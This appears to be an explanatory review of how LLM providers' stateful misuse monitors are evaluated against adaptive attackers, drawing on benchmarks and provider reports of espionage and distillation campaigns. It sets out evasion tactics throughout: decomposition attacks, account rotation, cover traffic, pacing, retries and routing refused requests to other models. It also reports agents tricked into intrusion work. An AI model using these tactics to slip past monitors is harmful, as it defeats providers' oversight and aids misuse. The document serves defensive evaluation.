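# Testing conversation-level and account-level misuse monitors against attackers who adapt

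## Background: what these monitors watch and what it means for an attacker to adapt

Companies that offer large language models as a service use programs called monitors to check their traffic for misuse, such as fraud, malware, help with weapons, or the bulk copying of a model's answers to train a rival. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), most services rely on stateless monitors, which judge only the current request. This works when the request's purpose is clear, but fails when someone spreads the purpose over many requests that each look harmless alone. A stateful monitor tries to detect such misuse by also using earlier requests from the same conversation, the same account or other accounts. Attackers who know or suspect that such a monitor exists can change what they send, when they send it and from where, so a test of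 the monitor has to include an attacker who adapts to it.

### How a harmful task comes apart

Suppose a newspaper buries a prize and prints a riddle that leads to it, and an AI provider promises the paper that its assistant will not solve the riddle. Finding the prize stands in for a harmful task. When a contestant pastes in the whole riddle, the assistant refuses. The contestant then asks four separate questions: what a Latin motto means, what year a certain railway bridge opened, how to find a six-figure grid reference on a map, and which footpaths near a village stay dry in winter. Students, railway enthusiasts and walkers ask such questions every day. The assistant answers all four, and the contestant combines the answers to work out where to dig.

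This is a decomposition attack, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers. Sun and colleagues include a task in their study only if the service refuses a direct request for it and the attacker's own, weaker model cannot do it unaided. The weaker model must still be able to break the task into requests that a stateless monitor ought to allow, and no single answer can be enough to complete the task.

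Much of the difficulty lies in the word "ought". Researchers call the railway enthusiast who asks about the bridge a matched control, meaning a harmless user who requests the same capability as a step in an attack. The enthusiast's question can match the contestant's word for word, so a monitor that looks only at that request must block both or neither. Reading the request more carefully doesn't help, because the difference lies in how the answer is used afterwards.

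An attacker goes to this trouble only if the provider's model adds something. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give the attacker a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with them. They define misuse uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and r_weak the share the weak model completes alone. If free software could solve the riddle, a monitor that stopped the contestant would have prevented nothing. For the same reason, a test built on easy tasks says little about a monitor's worth.

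### Conversation, account, group of accounts

Every stateful monitor has an accumulation unit, the set of requests over which it adds up evidence.

The conversation is the smallest of these. A monitor that reads the whole exchange has a fair chance of catching a contestant who asks all four questions in one conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of this kind on self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the wider conversation can. However, the monitor has no evidence from other conversations, and the contestant can easily ask each question in a new chat.

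An account-level monitor carries evidence from one conversation to the next. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a layered one that Anthropic built. A language model first condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens (word fragments). A further pass reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and reports on the overall pattern. The paper gives the example of a single request to click a button on a website, which looks the same whether it comes from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

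Account-level monitoring depends on each account representing one actor. Brown and colleagues make this assumption in their 2025 benchmark, and they acknowledge in discussing the threat model that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts. Rotation takes effort, since each new account may need its own payment method and verification, and the switching can itself look suspicious. A monitor can also mistake several people for one actor. If a library's visitors share one account, its history may contain all four treasure-hunt questions even though no visitor is a contestant.

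Monitors that work on groups of accounts try to detect misuse that an attacker hides by rotating accounts. They need some form of linkage, the provider's ability to tell that two accounts or sessions belong to the same actor. Payment, device and network records are the obvious evidence, but if an attacker has scrubbed those, the provider can still use the content of the requests. Anthropic's Clio system, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), summarises and clusters conversations across many users, partly to find coordinated misuse that no individual conversation shows. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does something similar while requests are still arriving. The monitor converts each session into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together,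 and assigns the session to a cluster of similar sessions from other accounts. When enough suspicion has built up in a cluster, a language model reviews its sessions side by side.

Monitors can also use timing. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) looks at when requests arrive and when their answers finish, and ignores their content. Software that distributes work among many accounts often makes them take turns, which independent users do not do.

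Monitoring groups of accounts is difficult because ordinary people also act alike. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives the examples of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems and a company whose scripts may send near-identical prompts from several accounts. The timing method has the same weakness, because a legitimate business that spreads one queue of jobs over its own accounts produces the same pattern as an attack campaign. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish the accounts a provider can link from the party that pools the answers. Four accounts that ask the four treasure-hunt questions may belong to one contestant or to four strangers, and the provider's log can be identical in both cases.

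Responses to an alarm also vary. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* distinguishes steering or stopping a response in real time from acting against an account after investigating its pattern of violations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag an account or a conversation for further assessment. Findings at one level can also affect safeguards at the other. Under the safeguards in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts that the company has assessed as higher risk meet broader refusals and a monitor with a wider context. The form of the response matters to an attacker, who sees a refusal immediately but learns nothing from a silent flag until the account is banned.

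### What the attacker can vary

Sun and colleagues let the attacker choose independently what a request says and which identity sends it. The contestant can reword the bridge question as long as the answer still supplies the year, though a vaguer question may bring back a less useful answer. The contestant can also choose the order of the questions, which determines how much they have already learned when the monitor first has evidence to react to.

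An attacker can place harmless requests between the harmful ones. This cover traffic dilutes or disguises the harmful requests, but it requires extra queries. It works most directly on a monitor that reads only an account's latest messages, because enough harmless messages push the older harmful ones out of the range it reads. Pacing means spacing requests in time so that they do not trigger a monitor's window or rate threshold, which makes the attack take longer. A slower form of pacing works against monitors whose thresholds are based on recent weeks of traffic, because a campaign that grows gradually through those weeks becomes part of the baseline.

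An attacker also chooses which account to use. An old account's history may help or hurt the attacker. A new account has no history, which may itself raise suspicion if harmless users rarely make such requests from new accounts.

The last choice is whether to retry after a block, which can greatly raise the chance of success. If each of the four questions has an even chance of passing, a contestant who tries each one once collects all four answers about 6% of the time. With up to five attempts at each, the figure is 88%. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that a block has no further consequences. A stateful monitor is designed largely to make both assumptions false.

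All of these choices draw on the attacker budget, which is the people, time, queries, accounts, retries, money and knowledge that a test gives the attacker. The 6% and 88% figures describe the same monitor, so neither figure is very informative unless the number of retries is reported with it.

### What the attacker may know

Knowledge is the part of the budget that differs most from one test to another.

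| What the attacker knows | What this makes possible | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the monitor | Sending requests prepared in advance | Whether a change would help |
| ALLOW/BLOCK decisions | Dropping what fails and repeating what passes | Scores, near misses and silent flags |
| A local copy of the monitor | Rehearsing attacks where the provider cannot observe them | Other users' traffic and the provider's current state |
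| Full internal access | Watching the running monitor respond to each attempt | Little, apart from future changes to the system |

A static evaluation uses attacks that the testers fixed before the monitor was built, or chose without regard to it. An adaptive attacker chooses attempts using knowledge of the monitor or its past decisions. The attacker can adapt before sending anything, by studying the monitor's design, or during the attack, by watching what gets through. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes both static and adaptive tests, using a fixed set of adversarial prompts and attackers that read the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. Those tests target the model without the monitors that surround it in production.

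The rows of the table correspond only roughly to the access levels in other work, and papers differ in what they call "white-box" access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only a model's final output, attackers who also see its numerical scores, and white-box attackers who know its parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input changes the result. In the red-team exercise that Brown and colleagues ran on their 2026 cross-account monitor, white-box attackers' access included seeing suspicion scores and cluster assignments live and resetting the monitor's memory.

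A local copy is also less useful against a stateful monitor than a stateless one. An attacker with a copy of a stateless classifier can predict its verdict on any request, but a cross-account monitor's verdict depends on what everybody else has been sending, which the copy does not include. The copy can still be useful, because an attacker who knows how a monitor computes its score can arrange requests to lower that score. Khilar tried this attack on one of the detectors in the query-monitoring study.

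Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence's design and has ample computing power, as is standard in computer security, because they want to know whether a defence holds at all, not how laborious it is to break. This assumption guards against defences that work only while they stay secret. But providers of misuse monitors also care how much effort an attack takes. A monitor that forces an attacker to buy fifty accounts and wait three months has done some good even if the attacker eventually gets past it, and a test that assumes unlimited means cannot show how much. Providers therefore need both tests that give the attacker full access and tests that limit the attacker's resources and track what the attacker spends.

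### How testers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes despite the defence. Sun and colleagues count a success only when the attacker has received every piece the task requires. Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, and it depends on whether an attack means a whole campaign or a single account. Brown and colleagues (2026) count a campaign as caught once the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. If a monitor flags one account in a campaign of a hundred, its recall is 100% by that rule but 1% when counted by account.

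Recall and attack success rate don't have to add up to 100%. If the monitor blocks the contestant's fourth question, but the contestant rewords it and gets the answer, the attack has been caught and has also succeeded.

Time to detection, the number of harmful steps or the length of time before the monitor first flags an attack, helps to tell such cases apart. Brown and colleagues count the attacker's turns and record zero when the monitor denies the first harmful one. They assign a completely missed attack its full length. This keeps the average finite but makes a miss look like a late catch, so the figure is best read alongside recall.

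The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests, conversations or accounts that the monitor flags, and the three can differ enormously. Take a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. If its errors are independent, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag. It matters just as much which harmless users the testers counted. Sun and colleagues measure the block rate on matched controls separately from the rate on unrelated background requests, and combine the two as

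overall rate = p × (rate on matched controls) + (1 − p) × (rate on background requests),

where p is the share of harmless requests that are matched controls. Let p be 1%, and let the monitor block 20% of matched controls and 0.1% of everything else. The overall rate is then about 0.3%, which sounds gentle, although one in five of the requests most like the attacker's has met a refusal.

AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, summarises how well a monitor ranks cases. It equals the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag a tenth or a half of all users. Providers use strict thresholds that flag far fewer users, and at those thresholds a monitor with a high AUC can still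 miss most harmful cases.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, it depends directly on how common attackers are. For example, a service might have 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them belonging to attackers, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, both counted by account.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
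| Attackers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless users | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All accounts | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

About 90 of the roughly 10,090 flagged accounts are attackers, a precision of 0.9%. Automatically banning flagged accounts would ban 111 harmless users for every attacker. Yet on a test set split evenly between attackers and harmless users, the same monitor would have a precision of 99%. For half of the flags on the imagined service to be correct, with recall unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless account in 11,000.

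This is one reason to treat a flag as the start of a closer look. Suppose a second check clears 99% of the harmless accounts on the list and keeps 90% of the attackers. About 100 harmless accounts and 81 attackers remain, which is few enough for human reviewers to work through. The gain depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. That is least likely for matched controls, because the resemblance to attack steps that triggered the monitor may also mislead the reviewer.

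## Reports from deployed services: how real campaigns spread their requests

Attackers on real services already split tasks, rotate accounts and hide among other people's requests. Most public information about this comes from providers, who describe campaigns after stopping them, and from US government agencies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published several detailed reports.

### An espionage campaign made of routine jobs

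According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, succeeding in a handful of cases. The group's software divided each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning a network for weaknesses or testing whether a password worked, and handed them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate in isolation. The software tracked the attack and combined results from many sessions, so no agent needed information about the whole attack. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

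The matched controls for this campaign are real security testers, who run similar scans with the same publicly available tools. Anthropic says it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the attack was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, faster than any human operator could. The group had split the task across sessions but does not seem to have tried to slow its requests. A test that copied this campaign exactly would make any monitor that counts requests look better than it is, and would not show how well the monitor would work if the same group took three months.

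Investigators spent the ten days after the first flag mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. Anthropic does not say how many accounts the group used or how long it had been active before that flag.

An attacker can split a task without such machinery. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, includes a Russia-based buyer who used Claude to route goods around European trade controls. The work consisted of mundane price requests, tender documents and supplier searches. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings for a director, and these openly called the scheme a way around the controls. If the buyer had written the briefings elsewhere, the account's history would have contained much less to suggest a crime.

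### How thinly campaigns spread their requests

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. In an illicit distillation campaign, a company covertly collects answers in bulk from a rival's model, and often no single request is harmful.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) was the company's first disclosure of distillation campaigns. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) to three Chinese labs, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each over the whole period.

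The September report covers further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic gives enough detail on three of the campaigns to calculate a daily average per account.

| Campaign | Accounts | Traffic | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million exchanges in a day | about 860 |
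| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 requests in 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 requests in ten days | about 6 |

A limit on requests per account might have caught Alibaba's accounts, which sent a request every 100 seconds on average, day and night. It would have been nearly useless against the other two campaigns, because many ordinary customers send more than 13 requests a day. But these rates are averages. Some accounts may have sent far more requests than the average, and accounts banned or added partway through a campaign were active for only some of the days.

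Attackers with far fewer resources also rotate accounts. One person in Bangladesh used 29 of them to mass-produce fake political news, partly to avoid detection. A test attacker with five accounts therefore has fewer than this one person used. At the other extreme, Anthropic found a single reseller network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Campaigns also vary how they reach the model. According to the February disclosure, Moonshot used several types of account and several access routes, which made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on distillation. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI among the firms the agencies accuse. The companies sent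 requests through the providers' own interfaces, cloud platforms, third-party aggregators and grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok models as well as Claude. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied similar US accusations earlier in the year, TechRadar reported.

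The route attackers use to reach a service affects how easily their accounts can be linked, because payment and network records may describe an intermediary instead of the customer behind it. A test that runs every attack account through one interface omits this difficulty.

### Real customers as cover

Attackers normally have to send extra queries as cover traffic, but a reseller can use its customers' requests instead. The network of 20,000 accounts mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated paying customers. Such cover is also more convincing than anything a tester is likely to invent, because real people wrote the requests for their own reasons.

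Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, while the customers believed they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model. It kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted training data from them. The customer requests that disguised the campaign were largely the same ones that supplied the training data. A monitor that groups similar sessions from different accounts would probably find little to group, since the requests were as varied as Moonshot's customers. Detection would have to rely mainly on evidence about the accounts themselves, such as shared infrastructure.

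Some attackers hide inside a legitimate customer's account. A French-speaking hacktivist collected API keys (the credentials that let a customer's software use a model) that their owners had accidentally exposed. The hacktivist's software rotated among the stolen keys so that its requests blended with the owners' traffic, and the campaign ran on such keys for a month. This reverses the problem of account rotation, because one account now contains two actors. The account's history is long and mostly innocent, and a ban would harm the victim who owns it. A test that gives the attacker only new accounts cannot measure how a monitor handles such accounts.

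### What attackers did after a block or a ban

The September report also contains direct evidence of adaptation. One lab that wanted to extract Claude's hidden reasoning first sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The lab then built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked. In terms of the earlier table on attacker knowledge, this attacker needed only to see which requests succeeded. A static evaluation on the test requests would have given the safeguards an excellent score, even though the lab had learned from those requests which techniques worked.

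Bans delayed campaigns but often did not end them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests labs were renting the same networks. So a group of linked accounts may belong to a reseller with several clients, and a monitor that treats the group as one attacker will misjudge what each client is doing.

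Another operator ran a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic began investigating in May 2026, after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on altering a virus. It banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. The platform also used a service with zero data retention, which means requests are not stored, so a stateful monitor can add up only whatever scores or metadata the provider keeps.

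This operator also adapted by dividing work among providers. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Its developers wrote a test that failed if such a request still reached Claude. As a result, Anthropic's logs increasingly contained only the harmless-looking part of the work. Zhipu, the lab behind Z.AI, switched models manually. It gave up on extracting cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because its staff judged those models' safeguards weaker.

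Every accumulation unit discussed so far covers activity on only one provider's service. A test against a single provider can still represent attackers who spread their work beyond that service by letting the attacker complete some steps elsewhere, as Sun and colleagues do with the attacker's own weaker model.

### What providers disclose about detection

Anthropic linked the accounts in the February campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases through other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. An attacker who read the disclosure could correct several of these mistakes, so a monitor that works against the February campaigns may not work against the next ones.

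The company has also built classifiers for distillation traffic, and it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all the organisation's accounts together. It can require users to verify their identity and bans those who don't. This makes errors harder to count, because a harmless customer who cannot or will not produce the right document ends up in the same category as an attacker with a false name.

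Neither distillation disclosure gives the recall of these methods or their false-positive rate, per request or per account. Without the false-positive rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the detectors also flag many legitimate businesses. The disclosures also omit time to detection. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and called the resulting view of a campaign's life cycle unprecedented, which suggests that it had usually discovered such campaigns later. Even this campaign totaled over 13 million exchanges.

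Anthropic reports individual failures more openly. In a group of Chinese surveillance operations, Claude refused one user's request but complied when the user tried again, and in another case it helped across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Two toxin-research projects went largely unimpeded because the biological classifier was not designed to block their subject. Another researcher, working on avian influenza, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, where the company judges that the help was mostly clerical. A test that counted only whether the researcher got answers would miss this effect, which Brown and colleagues' measure of misuse uplift would capture.

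### The campaigns nobody reports

Real attackers have used stolen accounts, real customers' requests as cover, replacement pools and several providers at once, so a test that excludes these tactics needs a reason. The reports cannot establish how common each tactic is or what share of campaigns the monitors catch.

Nearly every case enters the record because someone detected it. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through its automated safeguards and its own investigators, so the traits the accounts share partly reflect what those safeguards and investigators are set up to detect.

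Suppose that 50 fast campaigns and 50 slow ones run on a service in a year, and that its monitors catch 80% of the fast ones and 10% of the slow ones. The provider's annual report would then describe 40 fast campaigns and 5 slow ones, and readers would conclude that attackers seldom spread out their requests. The monitors would also score close to 100% on a test set built from these 45 known cases, because they have already caught all of them, even though their true recall across the 100 campaigns is 45%.

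Tips from outsiders partly address this problem, because they can alert the provider to campaigns its own monitors have not noticed. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group, and found a Kenyan one after OpenAI passed on information about a repeat offender. If outsiders reported 20 campaigns and the monitors had already flagged 12 of them, a first estimate of recall would be 60%. The provider would have to record every tip, including those about accounts it had already banned. The estimate also assumes that outsiders and monitors do not tend to notice the same campaigns. Outsiders mostly notice operations that leave public traces, such as fake news sites, so even a careful count of tips would reveal little about slow campaigns whose results stay private.

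## Fixed test sets: what they measure and what they hold constant

In a fixed test set, researchers know where every attack is, so they can count the ones a monitor misses. Providers' records, by contrast, leave out the campaigns that nobody noticed. Researchers can also run several monitors on the same attacks and compare the results. But they have to decide in advance how the attacks are worded, how common the attacks are and what the harmless users are doing, and these decisions can change a score as much as the choice of monitor does.

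### Choosing the attacks

Brown and colleagues designed their 2025 test set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), to contain only questions that an attacker needs a strong model's help to answer. They started from WMDP, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 versions that were more dangerous. They then applied three filters in turn. The first kept the 4,042 questions for which several strong models willing to answer harmful questions agreed on the answer. The second kept the 1,227 of those that guarded Claude models refused. The third kept only those that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates. The set also has some cybersecurity questions.

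The difficulty filter was by far the strictest. For most of the questions that reached it, weak models gave the correct answer at least twice in five runs. Lucky guesses explain some of this, but much of what guarded models refuse seems to be already available from free ones.

Such strict filters leave only 50 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions when asked directly and 50.6% under a decomposition attack that made up to twelve calls per question. The best jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals, reached 18.7%, and the gap between the two attacks is far too large to be noise. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the best jailbreak scored 67.3% and the decomposition attack 65.6%, and 50 questions are too few to show which attack is stronger.

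Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues built DecomposedHarm in 2025 to test monitors that follow a conversation as it unfolds. It includes tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email and web search. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reuses 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm. Each harmful task consists of three to thirteen requests, and a label marks the request that makes the goal achievable.

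Test sets can also draw their attacks from real campaigns. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) recreates parts of 24 campaigns from public reports, including the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code. In six of them, nobody has confirmed that the attackers used a language model. The researchers split each campaign into 4 to 16 fragments and made 100 versions of it by changing details such as file names, for a total of 25,400 fragments. A language model then reworded fragments until a stateless judge allowed them. Within ten rounds, the share that passed rose from about 60% to nearly 100%. The researchers also ran the fragments in an isolated test environment to check that together they still achieved the campaign's goal.

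The judge does little better than chance on the finished set because the researchers selected fragments that it allows. Its low score shows that an attacker with ten rounds of feedback can get past that judge, but not how often stateless monitors miss campaigns as attackers actually wrote them.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) shows the effect of rewording by releasing the same 26 attacks in two versions, original and reworded. Each attack spans several sessions with an AI agent. A judge that saw one session at a time flagged 113 sessions in the original version. A stronger model then reworded each flagged session for up to six rounds, keeping the web addresses, file names and other details that connect the sessions, and got 90 of the 113 past the judge.

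| What the monitor sees | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | Ordinary harmless cases flagged | Attack-like harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions in full | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 highest-ranked fragments from all sessions | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

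The attack plans are identical in both versions, but the session-level judge appears perfect on one and mediocre on the other. The rewording also lowered the performance of the two monitors that combine sessions, although the rewriting model received no feedback from either. Reading the full log did not prevent the drop, even though every log fitted easily into the model's context window.

### Scores and the mix of traffic behind them

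Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an open model that classifies single requests as safe or unsafe. The harmful prompts came from BSD questions and the harmless ones from the original WMDP questions, which guarded models almost always answer. The monitor's AUC was 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on decompositions. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the prompts, which came from the same attacking model as the rest, its AUC rose to 0.89 and 0.76. Even after this training, it ranked a harmful fragment below a harmless one about a quarter of the time. An account-level version did better, although adding harmless requests to the history weakened it.

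Monitors that follow a whole conversation score much higher on DecomposedHarm's tasks. Pramod and colleagues reran the nine monitor prompts from the original study with Gemma 4, a small open model, and found AUCs between 0.84 and 0.96. When limited to flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations, five of the nine prompts caught 93% to 95% of harmful ones. The other four could not meet the limit at any threshold, because they gave the highest possible score to too many harmless conversations.

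Conversation-level monitors need to know which requests belong together. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes that information from its test set by putting 3.62 million requests in one anonymous stream. The set includes 8,681 harmful goals, 250,625 harmless tasks and 603,842 standalone questions. The researchers used the same three models to split both the goals and the tasks into smaller requests, so a monitor cannot succeed merely by recognising a splitting model's style. They kept a harmful split only if the combined answers received the highest rating for harm.

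TwinGate, the monitor tested on this stream, converts each request into an embedding. It is trained to place fragments of the same harmful goal close together, and it blocks a request that lands near an earlier one. A second, untrained embedding model detects near-repeats of earlier requests and gives them the same verdict. TwinGate caught 77% of harmful goals, meaning it blocked at least one fragment of each, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It cannot catch an attack before the second fragment, because the first has no earlier one to match. On average, the first block came at position 2.65. Requiring three similar earlier requests instead of one reduced the share of goals caught to 51% and moved the average first block to position 4.11.

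The monitor's low false-positive rate can still produce many wrong blocks because it applies to so many requests. The test portion is about a tenth of the data, or roughly 870 harmful goals among 360,000 requests. At the reported rates, the monitor would catch about 670 goals and wrongly block up to 700 harmless requests. Harmful goals make up about 1% of the tasks in this set. If they were a hundred times rarer on a real service, there would be about 100 wrong blocks for every goal caught.

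The FragBench results show the same effect within a single study. Mehta and colleagues trained seven detectors to recognise harmful tool-use events, such as reading a file or contacting a server. The detectors' F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) were between 0.88 and 0.96 over the whole set, but the best detector's F1 on individual campaigns ranged from 0.06 to 0.81.

The lowest-scoring campaign may have ranked last because it had few events, rather than because it was better hidden. The researchers scored each campaign's events together with all the harmless test events, and the best detector's accuracy stayed close to 95% every time. That implies it wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless events in every comparison. When a campaign had few events, these false flags far outnumbered the correct ones. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason.

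### Which harmless cases the monitor meets

The attack-like harmless cases in Azarafrooz's set are long runs of routine approvals followed by one more, and instructions split between parallel agents for innocent reasons. All three monitors flagged these more often than ordinary work. The monitor that read all sessions in full made no errors on ordinary cases but flagged half of the attack-like ones, so an average over both groups would have hidden its main weakness. Each group has only 14 cases, so the rates are very uncertain. For example, three flags out of 14 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 51%. Azarafrooz therefore presents the set as a guide to broad patterns and warns against using it to rank models.

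TwinGate's harmless requests are much easier. Sun, Li and colleagues took them from general instruction collections and discarded any that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. This keeps harmful requests out of the harmless group, but it also removes harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. Such a filter would probably remove most matched controls. The 0.2% rate therefore describes background traffic, and the monitor may block matched controls far more often.

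Mehta and colleagues recorded FragBench's attack logs by running attack fragments in a sandbox, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the harmless logs without running anything. In an early version, every harmless task took a single session, and the detectors could tell the two groups apart almost trivially. The researchers then matched task lengths and file sizes more closely, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain. The detectors use features such as response size in bytes and the number of failed steps, so they may partly have learned to tell real logs from invented ones. Running a few hundred harmless tasks through the same sandbox would show how much of the detectors' score depends on that difference.

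Harmless cases can also be so similar to the attacks that a monitor has to judge something other than the text itself. Pramod and colleagues include prompt injections as well as decomposition attacks. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. In the harmless transcripts for these attacks, the agent also reads the planted instruction but ignores it. A monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.96 on decomposition attacks, where the harmless cases are ordinary tasks, and 0.52 on injections. A monitor that saw the same text but judged only the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on injections.

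### When a flag counts

DecomposedHarm's original scoring accepts any flag up to the labelled request that puts the goal within reach. A monitor can therefore earn full credit by flagging a harmful conversation at its first message, before there is any evidence. Pramod and colleagues' benchmark uses a stricter rule. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its tool calls, producing about 6,200 transcripts, including controls and injections. The researchers ran 17 monitor configurations on these transcripts.

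The rule depends on three points in a harmful transcript:

- E is the first message in which the agent commits to any harmful action.
- O is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal.
- O_exec is the first tool call at or after O, which the researchers treat as the moment of execution.

The harm window runs from E to O_exec. The monitor gives messages a suspicion score, and its first flag, t*, is the first message whose score reaches the threshold. The monitor earns credit for a harmful transcript only if

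E ≤ t* ≤ O_exec.

One transcript in the set has 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, but a flag there is too early because a draft harms nobody. The window for a timely flag opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects the replies and logs in with a stolen password. At message 67 it commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker, and the window closes with the tool call at message 68. A flag at message 71 is too late because the agent has already sent the data.

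AUC cannot reflect such errors, because the researchers compute it from the highest score in each transcript, wherever that score occurs. Suppose three monitors score a ten-message transcript whose window covers messages 6 to 8. Each gives one message a 9 and the rest a 2, but the 9 falls on message 3 for the first monitor, message 7 for the second and message 10 for the third. If the monitors give the same scores on every other transcript, their AUCs are identical, but only the second earns credit under the window rule.

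The results show that the two measures can be far apart. These figures are for decomposition attacks, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and at most 10% of harmless transcripts flagged.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The content of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
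| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotes that a separate model call extracts | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC has the worst timing of the four. Nearly all the badly timed flags are early. The true figures for timing are probably lower, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each measure on the same harmless transcripts they used for scoring. Fixing the threshold beforehand lowered the share inside the window by about 12 percentage points on average.

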